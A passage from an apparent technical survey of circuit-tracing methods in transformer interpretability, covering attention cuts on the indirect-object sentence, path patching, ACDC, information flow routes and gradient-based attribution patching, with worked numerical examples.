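The paper calls it "hemorrhage" when a blunt cut breaks the model instead of removing one piece of information. It suggests that this may happen at "and", the third token, which can read only "When", "Mary" and itself, so one cut removes a large share of its input.

Their own results on a longer prompt, a piece of Python code, count against this explanation. They found unexplained arrows from the first token and the first line break to much later tokens, as far away as position 564. A token that late can attend to hundreds of others, so, as they admit, a shortage of sources can't explain why it would depend on one near the start.

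These arrows share a source. Heads often put spare attention on the first token, and Geva and colleagues saw large drops when they hid it. If heads do this throughout the text, cutting attention to that token could do harm at any distance. An early line break might serve the same purpose in code, though the project did not check.

Resting attention does not by itself explain the results, however, because the zero pattern leaves all other weights as they were. Take a head at "and" that puts weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on "When", "Mary" and "and", and suppose that its values there are single numbers:

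| Values at the three tokens | Normal output | Zero pattern on "When" | Masking "When" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2, 4, −2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the head puts nearly all its attention on "When", which contributes nothing to the output, so the zero pattern has no effect. Masking has a large effect because it shifts all the attention to two words that had received almost none. In the second row, "When" supplies a constant, and the zero pattern removes nearly the whole output.

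If resting heads caused the arrow from "When" to "and", they must have been reading something from "When" that later layers use. It could be a constant, the same in every sentence, such as GPT-2's value bias if the software had left it in the sum. That would count as damage for this task. It could also be information about how the sentence begins, in which case the arrow is real but unrelated to the choice of name. The project's experiments don't distinguish between these cases.

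Simple tests could check whether damage explains the arrows around "and". Replacing the value at "When" with its average over many openings would remove only the part specific to this opening, so any arrow that remained would reflect more than a lost constant. A longer opening would test the paper's explanation, since "and" would no longer be third. Wang and colleagues found that extra words at the start made no difference to the position information that the circuit uses, so the expected connections should remain while any damage due to an early position fades. Adding a neutral padding token at the front would give the heads another token to attend to by default. For now, the damage explanation is a plausible conjecture.

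### Getting by with fewer runs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the length of the text. Fourteen tokens make 91 pairs, but the code prompt makes about 160,000, each of which needs its own run of the model. The project's authors built three ways to save runs. (Estimates from gradients save more, at some cost in accuracy.)

Backtracking starts from the last token, END, where the model makes its prediction. The experimenter measures every connection into END, keeps the source tokens whose effect passes a threshold, and then measures the connections into those tokens only. On the IOI sentence, the first step takes 13 runs. If IO and S2 pass, the next step takes one run for IO and nine for S2. If S1 and S1+1 then pass, they take three and four more runs. That makes 30 runs instead of 91, because the experimenter skips the connections into tokens such as "the" and "store". The arrows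 that the zero pattern actually produced also lead back through "gave" and "and", which would bring the total to 42.

Backtracking's main weakness is its threshold. If END can get the same information from either of two tokens, cutting one connection at a time may have little effect. Backtracking then drops both tokens and everything that feeds them, and no later step restores them. The connection from S1 to S2 is part of the known circuit but has an effect of only 0.1, so a threshold that looks cautious can still be too high.

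In bisecting, the experimenter splits the text into halves, measures the connection between them, and splits each half again. If two pieces come from different parent pieces, the experimenter measures the connection between them only if the connection between their parents was strong enough. This avoids thousands of tests between stretches of text that have little to do with each other. But helpful and harmful connections can cancel within a piece. The first half of the IOI sentence contains both "Mary", which END should read, and the first "John", which it should not, so the measured effect of that half is the net of the two. The paper also combines the two strategies by tracing back from the last token and bisecting the text before it at each step.

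Splitting divides the text at natural boundaries, such as line breaks between paragraphs or lines of code, and then punctuation between sentences. Each piece becomes one node in the graph. The code prompt has roughly 40 lines, so it has fewer than 1,000 pairs of lines.

### A function call in Pythia-2.8B

One test of splitting used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The prompt defines a `Point` class, three further classes named `A`, `B` and `C`, and several functions, including `calculate_circumference(circle: B)`. Near the end it creates three variables, `foo`, `bar` and `name`, one from each of `A`, `B` and `C`. The last line calls `calculate_circumference` and stops after the opening bracket. The correct continuation is `bar`, which is of type `B`. The names don't help, so the model has to combine the function's definition with the line that creates the variable,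 and these are far apart. A smaller Pythia model could not do this reliably.

Here the authors made an exception and ran the zero pattern on every pair of tokens. Apart from the arrows out of the first tokens, the graph had two clusters, one around the definition of `bar` and one around the definition of `calculate_circumference`, which are the two places a programmer would look. Most connections within the clusters were weak, typically just over 0.1, and did not stand out from irrelevant ones. The connection from the variable's name to the end of the prompt was by far the strongest. A list of the top ten single tokens would have missed most of the clusters.

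With the prompt split at line breaks, the ten strongest connections showed a clear flow from the relevant definitions to the function call. Redundancy can explain the difference from the token-to-token results. A function definition is still readable with one bracket or one word missing, apparently to the model as well as to a programmer, so no single token in the line is essential. Cutting off the whole line removes all the copies of the information together, so the effect of a line can be much larger than the effects of its tokens suggest.

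It can also be larger simply because cutting between larger pieces should do more general damage. A cut between two lines of 14 tokens each removes up to 196 connections, and with them a lot of attention weight. The prompt's irrelevant lines provide a partial control, since most are of similar length and did not have strong connections to the call. But two results remain unexplained. One is a strong arrow from the definition of `calculate_area` to that of `calculate_circumference`. The two functions look alike, so the model may use one as a pattern for processing the other, but this is speculation. The other is that the model did better when attention was cut within some of the other function definitions.

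The authors draw two hypotheses from this example. The first is that information in long prompts is spread over many tokens. The second is that information within a unit, such as a function definition, flows into a token near the unit's end, and the final position then copies it from there. The second hypothesis resembles what Geva and colleagues found for names of several words, where the final position usually needed to read only the last word of the name.

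The paper also infers that the model doesn't collect the information in punctuation, because the arrows run directly from the definitions to the call. The graph of lines is not enough to establish this. If each line break is grouped with the line before it, a model that stored each line's content in its line break would produce the same arrows. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could cut the call off from only the line breaks, and then from everything except the line breaks.

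### A larger comparison

We can't tell from a single sentence how much the results vary. Suppose the effect of cutting S1 to S2 has a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences (an invented figure). We could then learn almost nothing from one measurement of 0.1. An average over 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.02, so an effect of 0.1 would be clearly different from zero. Testing all 91 pairs with two interventions on 500 sentences takes 91,000 runs, which is practical on GPT-2 small.

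Work at Conjecture, an AI safety company, gives some idea of which sentences to include. In a method called input swap graphs, the experimenter takes about a hundred IOI prompts. For each prompt, the experimenter replaces one component's activation with its activation from every other prompt in turn, and records how much the output distribution changes. Prompts whose activations can be swapped without much effect form a cluster, and what the prompts in a cluster have in common suggests what the component encodes. For the output of name mover 9.9, the clusters matched the name of the indirect object. For the same head's queries, there were two clusters, which matched whether the subject's name comes first or second.

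The project's sentence has only one of these orders. In the other, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", the word after the first "John" is "and", so the expected route from S1 through S1+1 to S2 runs through the same word that had the suspicious arrows before. An arrow from "and" to the second "John" is part of the circuit in this order, though it looks like damage in the project's order. A comparison should therefore report the two orders separately before averaging them, and use openings of different lengths so that "and" is not always third.

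The swap graphs also showed two unexpected patterns. Some prompts in which the object was a "bone" behaved differently, perhaps because the model used the context instead of its usual rule. Head 9.7, a weak backup name mover, sorted prompts by the subject's gender. Conjecture doesn't know how the model uses this information, and the head's effect is small, but "Mary" and "John" differ in gender, so a larger comparison should include same-gender pairs such as "Mary" and "Alice".

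It would also need a baseline for the damage done by a cut. For each expected connection, the experimenter can cut control pairs in which the reading token has a similar position in the sentence and gives the source a similar amount of attention. An expected connection counts as found if cutting it has a larger effect than cutting its controls. This rule is better than requiring a place in the top ten, because the top ten always contains ten arrows, however many connections matter.

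The corruption method also needs a matching prompt for every sentence, which the project's researchers acknowledge as a drawback. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) make a similar criticism of patching in general and build their graphs without it. They work backwards from a prediction, calculate how much each part contributed to the vectors along the way, and keep only the most important nodes and edges. They report that this is about 100 times faster and that on known tasks the routes rely on the same specialised heads. *Information Flow Routes* includes a graph of this kind for the "Mary" prediction in GPT-2 small. Such a graph needs no second prompt and no cut that could break the model, so it could serve as another check on the arrows around "and". But a contribution to a vector does not necessarily affect the logit difference. Even if an arrow appeared in both kinds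 of graph, showing that the choice between the names depends on it would still require an intervention on many sentences.

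## Tracing which component feeds which

Cutting the attention between two tokens in every head doesn't show which heads carry the information or which later heads use it. Patching one head's output doesn't show this either, because it mixes the head's direct effect with its effect through later heads.

Suppose head A writes a number $a$, a later head B reads it and writes $3a$, and the logit difference is the sum of the two outputs. On the clean prompt $a = 1$, so the logit difference is 1 + 3 = 4. On the corrupted prompt $a = 0$. If we patch A's corrupted output into the clean run and let B recompute, the logit difference falls to 0, so A's total effect is 4. If we make the same patch but hold B at its clean output of 3, the logit difference falls only to 3. A's direct effect is 1, and the other 3 is its indirect effect through B. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because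 every step in this example is linear, which may not be true in a real transformer.

"Indirect effect" has another meaning in causal mediation analysis, where the natural indirect effect is the part of the effect of changing the prompt that passes through a given component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term this way, so a head's natural indirect effect includes its direct effect on the logits as well as its effect through later heads.

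### Path patching

Path patching measures the effect of one component on another along a chosen route. To test whether S-inhibition head 7.3 feeds the query of name mover 9.9, Wang and colleagues would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on an ordinary IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the ordinary prompt again with 7.3's output replaced by the one from the other prompt. Hold every other head at its saved clean output, but let the MLP layers and the normalisation recompute.
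3. During this run, work out the query that 9.9 would form from the altered residual stream, and save it.
4. Run the ordinary prompt a last time and change only 9.9's query, to the saved value. Let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the normal run, and average over many prompt pairs (they used more than 200).

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks routes that pass through them. If head 7.3 influences a head in layer 8, which in turn influences head 9.9, the method excludes that effect. It includes routes through MLP layers, so "direct" here means that no other attention head lies in between. Step 4 measures all downstream effects of the changed query. If the receiver is the logits, the experimenter can read the direct effect from the run in step 2.

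Path patching freezes other heads, so it misses effects between heads of the same kind, such as the dependence of later name movers and negative name movers on earlier ones. For that reason, Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary patching when they separated the name and position information in the output of the S-inhibition heads.

### Backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit by repeating this test with a new receiver each time. They began with the logits as the receiver, tested every head at END as a sender, and then used the heads they found as the next receivers.

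| Receiver | Senders that help | Senders that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Queries of the name movers at END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads at S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads at S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | 0.1, 3.0 |
| Keys of the induction heads at S1+1 | 2.2, 4.11 | |

Corrupting all four S-inhibition heads' routes to the name movers' queries together made the name movers put more attention on S1 and less on IO. This shift shows what the S-inhibition heads change in the name movers, which the drop in score alone does not, so it links the second step of the search to the first.

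Separating queries, keys and values reveals effects that patching a head's whole output would combine into a net result. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, for example, help through the S-inhibition heads' values but seem to have the reverse effect through those heads' keys. The queries of the S-inhibition and induction heads showed no significant direct effect.

The search did not cover every possible receiver. Wang and colleagues left out the name movers' values and keys on the basis of plausible arguments, not measurements. They skipped the values because these heads appear simply to copy the token they read, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little information about the task.

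The results of this kind of search also depend on the state of the model at the start. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with the name movers still disabled and found other heads with direct effects on the logits, from which they selected the eight backup name movers. A single search through the normal model would have missed the role of these heads.

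### Testing many routes together

In the IOI search, each experiment tested one sender. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each route through the network, so an experimenter can give each route its own copy:

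$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, the experimenter puts the corrupted prompt into $x_3$ and the clean prompt into the other three. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. To test a larger claim in the same way, the experimenter lists the routes that are supposed to matter and gives all the others the corrupted prompt. Testing routes one by one is infeasible in GPT-2 small, because a route can pass through any one of 12 heads or none in each of 12 layers. That makes $13^{12}$ routes, about 23 trillion, without counting the MLP layers or the token positions.

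Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a claim by how much of the effect it explains:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when the supposedly unimportant routes are corrupted}}{\text{average change when all the routes under study are corrupted}}$$

The score averages the size of the change on each example, so increases and decreases can't cancel. A score of 100% means that the listed routes reproduce the normal result on every example, and scores can fall below zero. A poor explanation can also score well. If the model is usually right and confident, corrupting everything produces a huge loss, and almost any claim looks good by comparison.

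They applied this test to the usual account of induction heads, in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In the simplest version of that account, the induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and its key depends only on the previous-token head. An extended version also lets the query and value use what the first-layer heads read from that token. It lets all first-layer heads supply the key with information about the preceding token, but not about earlier tokens.

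| Input to the induction heads | Simplest version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The textbook mechanism thus explained little more than a quarter of these heads' effect on ordinary web text. Most of the first improvement came from the query and the value. The key hardly improved, which suggests that the induction heads also use words before the preceding one. The test is strict because it counts every departure from the normal loss, and it was not run on GPT-2. Still, the result shows that a correct outline of a mechanism, such as that of the induction route in IOI, can leave out a great deal.

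### ACDC, an automated search

Choosing receivers and senders by hand takes a lot of work. In 2023 Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the backward search into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph with components as nodes and connections between them as edges:

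1. Start with all edges and set a threshold $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output. Take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and that of the reduced graph. If it rises by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put the edge back.
4. Repeat for the other edges into this node, then move to the next node towards the input.

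With $\tau = 0.05$, for example, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.13, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.16. The threshold limits the increase at each step but not the total, so many small increases can add up. The order of testing can matter too. If either of two heads is enough for the task, ACDC removes the first one it tests, and the second then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with such a pair, and ACDC found only one of the two heads.

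The ACDC experiment on IOI used 50 prompts from one template, with three-name prompts for the corrupted values. At a threshold of $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC kept nine heads in an eight-minute run, all of them in the published circuit. They come from three classes, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads (the paper is inconsistent about whether previous-token heads are the third). At $\tau = 0.00398$, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. It now found the previous-token heads and the negative name movers, but also heads that Wang and colleagues do not list, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

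A single threshold gives only one point of comparison, so Conmy and colleagues varied it and computed the area under the curve of true positives against false positives. An area of 1 means perfect separation of circuit edges from the rest, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which trains an on-off mask over the components, and with a head importance score computed from gradients. These are the areas for the edges of the IOI circuit:

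| Removed edges carry | Measure used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted values | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Corrupted values | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zeros | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zeros | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC has the best result in the table and also some of the worst. When activations are replaced with zeros, it does about as well as guessing, while the importance score's results barely change. The logit difference, the most reliable measure for a single patch, is a poor target for this search. The search is set up to maximize it, so removing a negative name mover counts as an improvement, and some small circuits reached a logit difference above 15. With this measure, ACDC did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold.

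Corrupted values also did better than zeros on two other language tasks with KL divergence as the metric. But in two small transformers compiled from explicit programs, ACDC recovered the correct circuit perfectly with zeros and scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted values.

The areas also depend on which edges count as correct. Wang and colleagues described connections mostly between classes of heads. To get individual edges, Conmy and colleagues linked every member of one class to every member of the next, and added all the links to and from the MLP layers. Many of the resulting 1,041 edges had never been tested separately, so an algorithm can score lower for leaving out an edge that has no effect.

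ACDC is now one option among many: *CircuitKIT* brings thirteen discovery algorithms into one library.

### What disappears when positions are pooled

In these IOI runs, ACDC did not distinguish token positions, so an edge between two components was either in the circuit at every position or absent. The result can show that the duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads, but not that the signal arrives at S2, which is the kind of detail that matters most when studying information flow between tokens.

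Conmy and colleagues also describe a case where separating the positions changed the explanation. GPT-2 small should continue "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with "she". ACDC, run on a graph that kept several of the words separate, found that heads 4.3 and 6.0 carry information about the name to "is", and heads 9.7 and 10.9 carry it from there to the end. The attention patterns in a normal run fit this route. A graph without positions would have listed the heads but not shown that the information passes through "is".

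Pooling effects across positions can also rank edges wrongly. If an edge has an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another, the sum is 0 and the edge appears to have no effect. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of 14 positions scores 14, ahead of an edge with an effect of 10 at the one position where it matters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measures both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Adding up many small effects instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the prompts changed.

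The remedy is to score each edge separately at each position, including the key, query and value edges that join two positions. The scores are estimated from gradients because patching every such edge would take too many runs. Scoring by position is simple when all prompts have the same length. For prompts of different lengths, the paper introduces a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. For example, "Black Plague" and "war" can both fill the span for the subject of a sentence. The method adds up the edge scores within each span and averages them over the prompts. A language model can write the schema and assign the tokens to spans, and does better when it is also told which tokens most affect the output.

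The resulting circuits matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits without positions, and on the greater-than task the difference was orders of magnitude. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a circuit without positions must include an edge at every position if it needs that edge at any of them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from automatic schemas did about as well as circuits from a human-designed schema. The fixed order of spans is a restriction for this task. If the spans are labeled IO and S1, prompts that mention "Mary" first and prompts that mention "John" first need separate circuits.

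### Information flow routes

All the methods so far need a second prompt. Two others trace routes by splitting up the numbers in a normal run. The first, from *Information Flow Routes*, works backwards from the final vector. If $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the contribution of $z_j$ is

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

divided by the total of these values over all the incoming vectors. The double bars with a 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to (3, 2), which has length 5. Their distances from the sum are 1, 4 and 5, so their proximities are 4, 1 and 0, and their shares are 80%, 20% and nothing. The method keeps every edge whose share exceeds a threshold and repeats the calculation for the vectors at the other end. Within an attention head, each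 source token supplies one vector, its value multiplied by the attention weight.

With a threshold of 0.03, the routes for IOI in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, plus several others that were active on nearly every prompt. Those others disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for three-name prompts, and they concluded that these heads perform general functions needed for any sentence of this kind. The previous-token heads were important for both kinds of prompt, so this comparison would not identify them as specific to IOI, although the induction route depends on them. For IOI, the paper compares its heads with the published list but reports no intervention on the routes.

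The claimed hundredfold speed-up compares 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC, a ratio of 96. The two times are for different tasks, since ACDC tests the effect of each edge and the routes only measure contributions.

Ferrando and Voita also call patching fragile, based on the greater-than task. The usual corrupted prompt replaces the year's last two digits with "01". By their measure, the same heads contributed on both the original and corrupted prompts, presumably because the model still has to choose a number above 01. With "00" instead, the greater-than heads became less important. This is a good reason to examine the corrupted prompt, and it agrees with what Zhang and Nanda found by patching IOI with different corruptions. But "fragile" is too strong, because changing the corrupted prompt changes what patching measures, and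 the results of Ferrando and Voita's own comparison also changed with the second prompt.

### Sparse attention decomposition

The second method explains why a head attends where it does. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start from the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$. They apply a singular value decomposition to the head's combined query-key matrix, which splits the score into 64 terms (leaving out the bias terms):

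$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term is large when the vector at $i$ points along $u_k$ and the vector at $j$ points along $v_k$. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. If the terms were 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they would discard the last four, which add up to −1, and keep 10 and 6. In GPT-2 small they typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly uses a single term, and S-inhibition head 8.6 uses about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

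Without filtering through the remaining directions, many earlier heads seem to contribute to the name movers' queries, and the known senders do not stand out. After filtering, head 8.6 stands out for both 9.9 and 10.0, and 7.3 and 7.9 are also visible for 9.9. To build a full trace, Franco and Crovella start at the three name movers, keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the contribution, and continue from any of these heads that puts more than half its attention on one token other than the first.

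They ran this on 256 IOI prompts. After they kept only the trace's most frequent edges, 52% of its heads belonged to the published circuit, and it included 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the other heads may also take part in the task. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds 4.11 and 8.6. Patching between prompts with the same verb would miss any information this head passes on about the verb. The trace also included heads in the first layers that write to the IO position and so affect the name movers' keys, a route that Wang and colleagues had not searched.

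Franco and Crovella then tested their edges by intervention. They removed from the earlier head's output only the part that lies along the selected directions, either for one later head or for everything downstream. In a second test, they doubled that part. For almost all the edges they tested, removal lowered the logit difference and doubling raised it, with larger changes for edges with more weight in the trace. This happened even though the edits usually changed the length of the residual stream by less than 1% and hardly changed its direction. Editing the signal for a single later head sometimes had a larger effect than editing it for everything downstream, presumably because other components alter the signal on its way.

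These tests support the edges in the trace but don't show that the trace is complete. The decomposition covers attention scores and leaves out the information in the values, which Wang and colleagues found to be the more important input to the S-inhibition heads. *Information Flow Routes* has the opposite gap because it takes the attention weights as given and follows only what the heads move. Its graph includes an S-inhibition head if the head adds a large vector at END, whether or not that vector redirects the name movers. To show that it does, an experimenter still has to change the S-inhibition head's contribution to a name mover's query and check whether the answer changes.

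## Estimating many interventions from gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every component, and a search such as ACDC requires one for every connection it tests. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but more than 30,000 connections between components. The exact number depends on what is treated as a separate connection. Conmy and colleagues counted 32,923, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491. Patching each connection on 100 prompts would take over three million runs.

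Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate of every patch's effect. It needs one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how the output responds to small changes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward runs, so the total is equivalent to about four runs. Exchanging every head at every position of the IOI prompt takes 2,016 runs, roughly 500 times as many. Nanda, who worked on the method with colleagues at Anthropic, estimates that it reduces computation by a factor of 30,000 for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens.

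### A straight-line estimate

Let $M(a)$ be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation $a$, with everything after that component recomputed. A patch changes $a$ to $a + \delta$. Its true effect is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\text{the estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta}_{\text{second-order term}} + \text{remainder}$$

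The gradient $\nabla M$ gives the rate at which the measure changes with each entry of $a$, and the Hessian $H$ gives the rates at which those rates change. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. For example, if the activation has two entries with gradient (0.5, −2), and the patch changes them by 4 and 0.5, the estimated change in the measure is 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so each further estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum. A head's estimate for the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position, and the estimates for the heads in a layer sum to the estimate for that layer's attention. Estimates from different layers can't be added this way, because the output of a head in layer 8 partly depends on the heads in layer 7.

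The estimate is exact only if the measure changes along a straight line. If $M(a) = a^2$ and a patch changes $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the patch changes $a$ by 2, so the estimate is 4. For a patch from 3 to 1, the true effect is −8, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −12. Gradients from the clean run (for noising) and from the corrupted run (for denoising) can therefore give the same head different scores.

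Two methods correct the estimate in this example. The first adds the second-order term, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to 8. The second, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path. The gradient rises steadily from 2 to 6, so its average is 4, and the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8. With a limited number of points, this method is approximate. For example, the gradients at 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 average 3.6, which gives an estimate of 7.2.

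Attention can produce much larger errors. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores of 6 and 0, so the first gets 99.75% of the weight. A patch lowers the first score to 0, and its weight falls to 50%. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a gradient of about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 1.5 percentage points. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 5.9 points, still far below the actual drop of almost 50.

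Underestimates like this are more harmful in a search than overestimates. A real patch will correct an overestimate, but a head that wrongly appears unimportant might never be looked at again.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Zhang and Wang found the same pattern on factual prompts in GPT-2 small, with a median error of 5.1% for heads, 32.8% for MLP neurons patched before their nonlinear step, and 42.1% for the residual stream.

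### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the method to connections, under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). The score for a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$s(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{v} M$$

where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. In the earlier example, where head B triples what head A writes, the gradient at B's input is 3 and A's output falls from 1 to 0, so the connection from A to B scores −3. The direct connection from A to the output scores −1. These are exactly the indirect and direct effects that path patching would find, because every step in that example is linear. The cost stays at two forward runs and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

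EAP-IG, a variant by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, uses integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps, runs the model forwards and backwards on each blend, and averages the gradients. This helps when the gradient on the clean prompt is close to zero. It increases the number of forward and backward passes to $m$, which still doesn't depend on the number of connections. Zhang and Wang timed both methods on 100 prompts in GPT-2 small, and EAP took 1.6 seconds and EAP-IG 4.9 seconds.

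Blending the inputs changes all components together, so EAP-IG no longer estimates the effect of changing only one. Suppose the measure is the product $ab$ of two heads' outputs, and the corrupted prompt raises both from 1 to 2. Patching either head alone raises the product from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. Along the blended path, the gradient for $a$ is $b$, which averages 1.5, so each head scores 1.5. The two scores sum to 3, the full change from 1 to 4, because the method splits the joint effect between the heads. An experimenter studying a circuit may want this, but the scores will differ from single-patch effects in ways that are not errors.

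Another version, EAP-IG-KL, measures the KL divergence from the clean output instead of the logit difference. It doesn't require a designated wrong answer, but it doesn't distinguish connections that raise the right name's score from those that lower it. The averaging is essential here because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so the gradient there is zero and plain EAP would score every connection zero.

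On IOI in GPT-2 small, all three versions agree well with the published circuit. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 144 heads by each version and used average precision to compare the rankings with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues list. Average precision is 1 if the 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order. The three versions scored between 0.86 and 0.89, and the first ten heads in the EAP-IG ranking all belong to the circuit.

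### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the single-pass design but change how the gradient passes back through the model. AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues, adds a correction for queries and keys, whose effects pass through the attention softmax. Its second correction, GradDrop, leaves out parts of the gradient to keep contributions from cancelling. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through the softmax, because the ordinary one tends to underestimate effects there.

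Zhang and Wang tested AtP* and GIM on heads in Pythia-410M, using 20 factual prompts and their own implementation of AtP*, which has no official one. The error was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 2.6% with GIM, and they list all three as requiring the same compute. Neither AtP* nor GIM helped much for neurons. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, GIM raised the error for the most important heads from 18.1% to 54.7%. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to rank connections rather than estimate each head's effect.

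Relevance patching (RelP), published in 2025 by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradient with a relevance signal. It computes this signal in one backward pass, using rules that conserve total relevance from one layer to the next, and multiplies it by the same activation difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with EAP-IG on IOI and five other tasks, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, their circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. These figures don't show which method is closer to real patching, but they are a good reason not to publish a circuit based on only one set of estimates.

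### Errors from later layers

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how later layers respond to a patch rather than from the patched component itself. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it worse, with errors above 750%.

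For attention heads, the claim is close to true by definition, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the neuron results. The experiment patches a head's output, which the model multiplies by a matrix and adds to the residual stream. Both steps are linear, so any nonlinearity has to come from later in the model.

To find doubtful estimates, Zhang and Wang compare the second-order term with the estimate itself:

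$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

A reliability score near 0 means that the straight line fits well, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For $a^2$ with a patch from 1 to 3, the score is 8 / (2 × 4) = 1. In the softmax example it is about 3, a clear sign that the estimate may be unreliable, even though the second-order term recovers little of the missing effect.

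The score catches most large errors but also gives many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects.

The same second-order term can also correct the estimate. The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, not the huge full Hessian, and differentiating the gradient once more gives that product. For large patches, where a single step can overshoot, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several smaller ones and correct each. They tested this on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The errors below are averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed as a share of the range of true effects.

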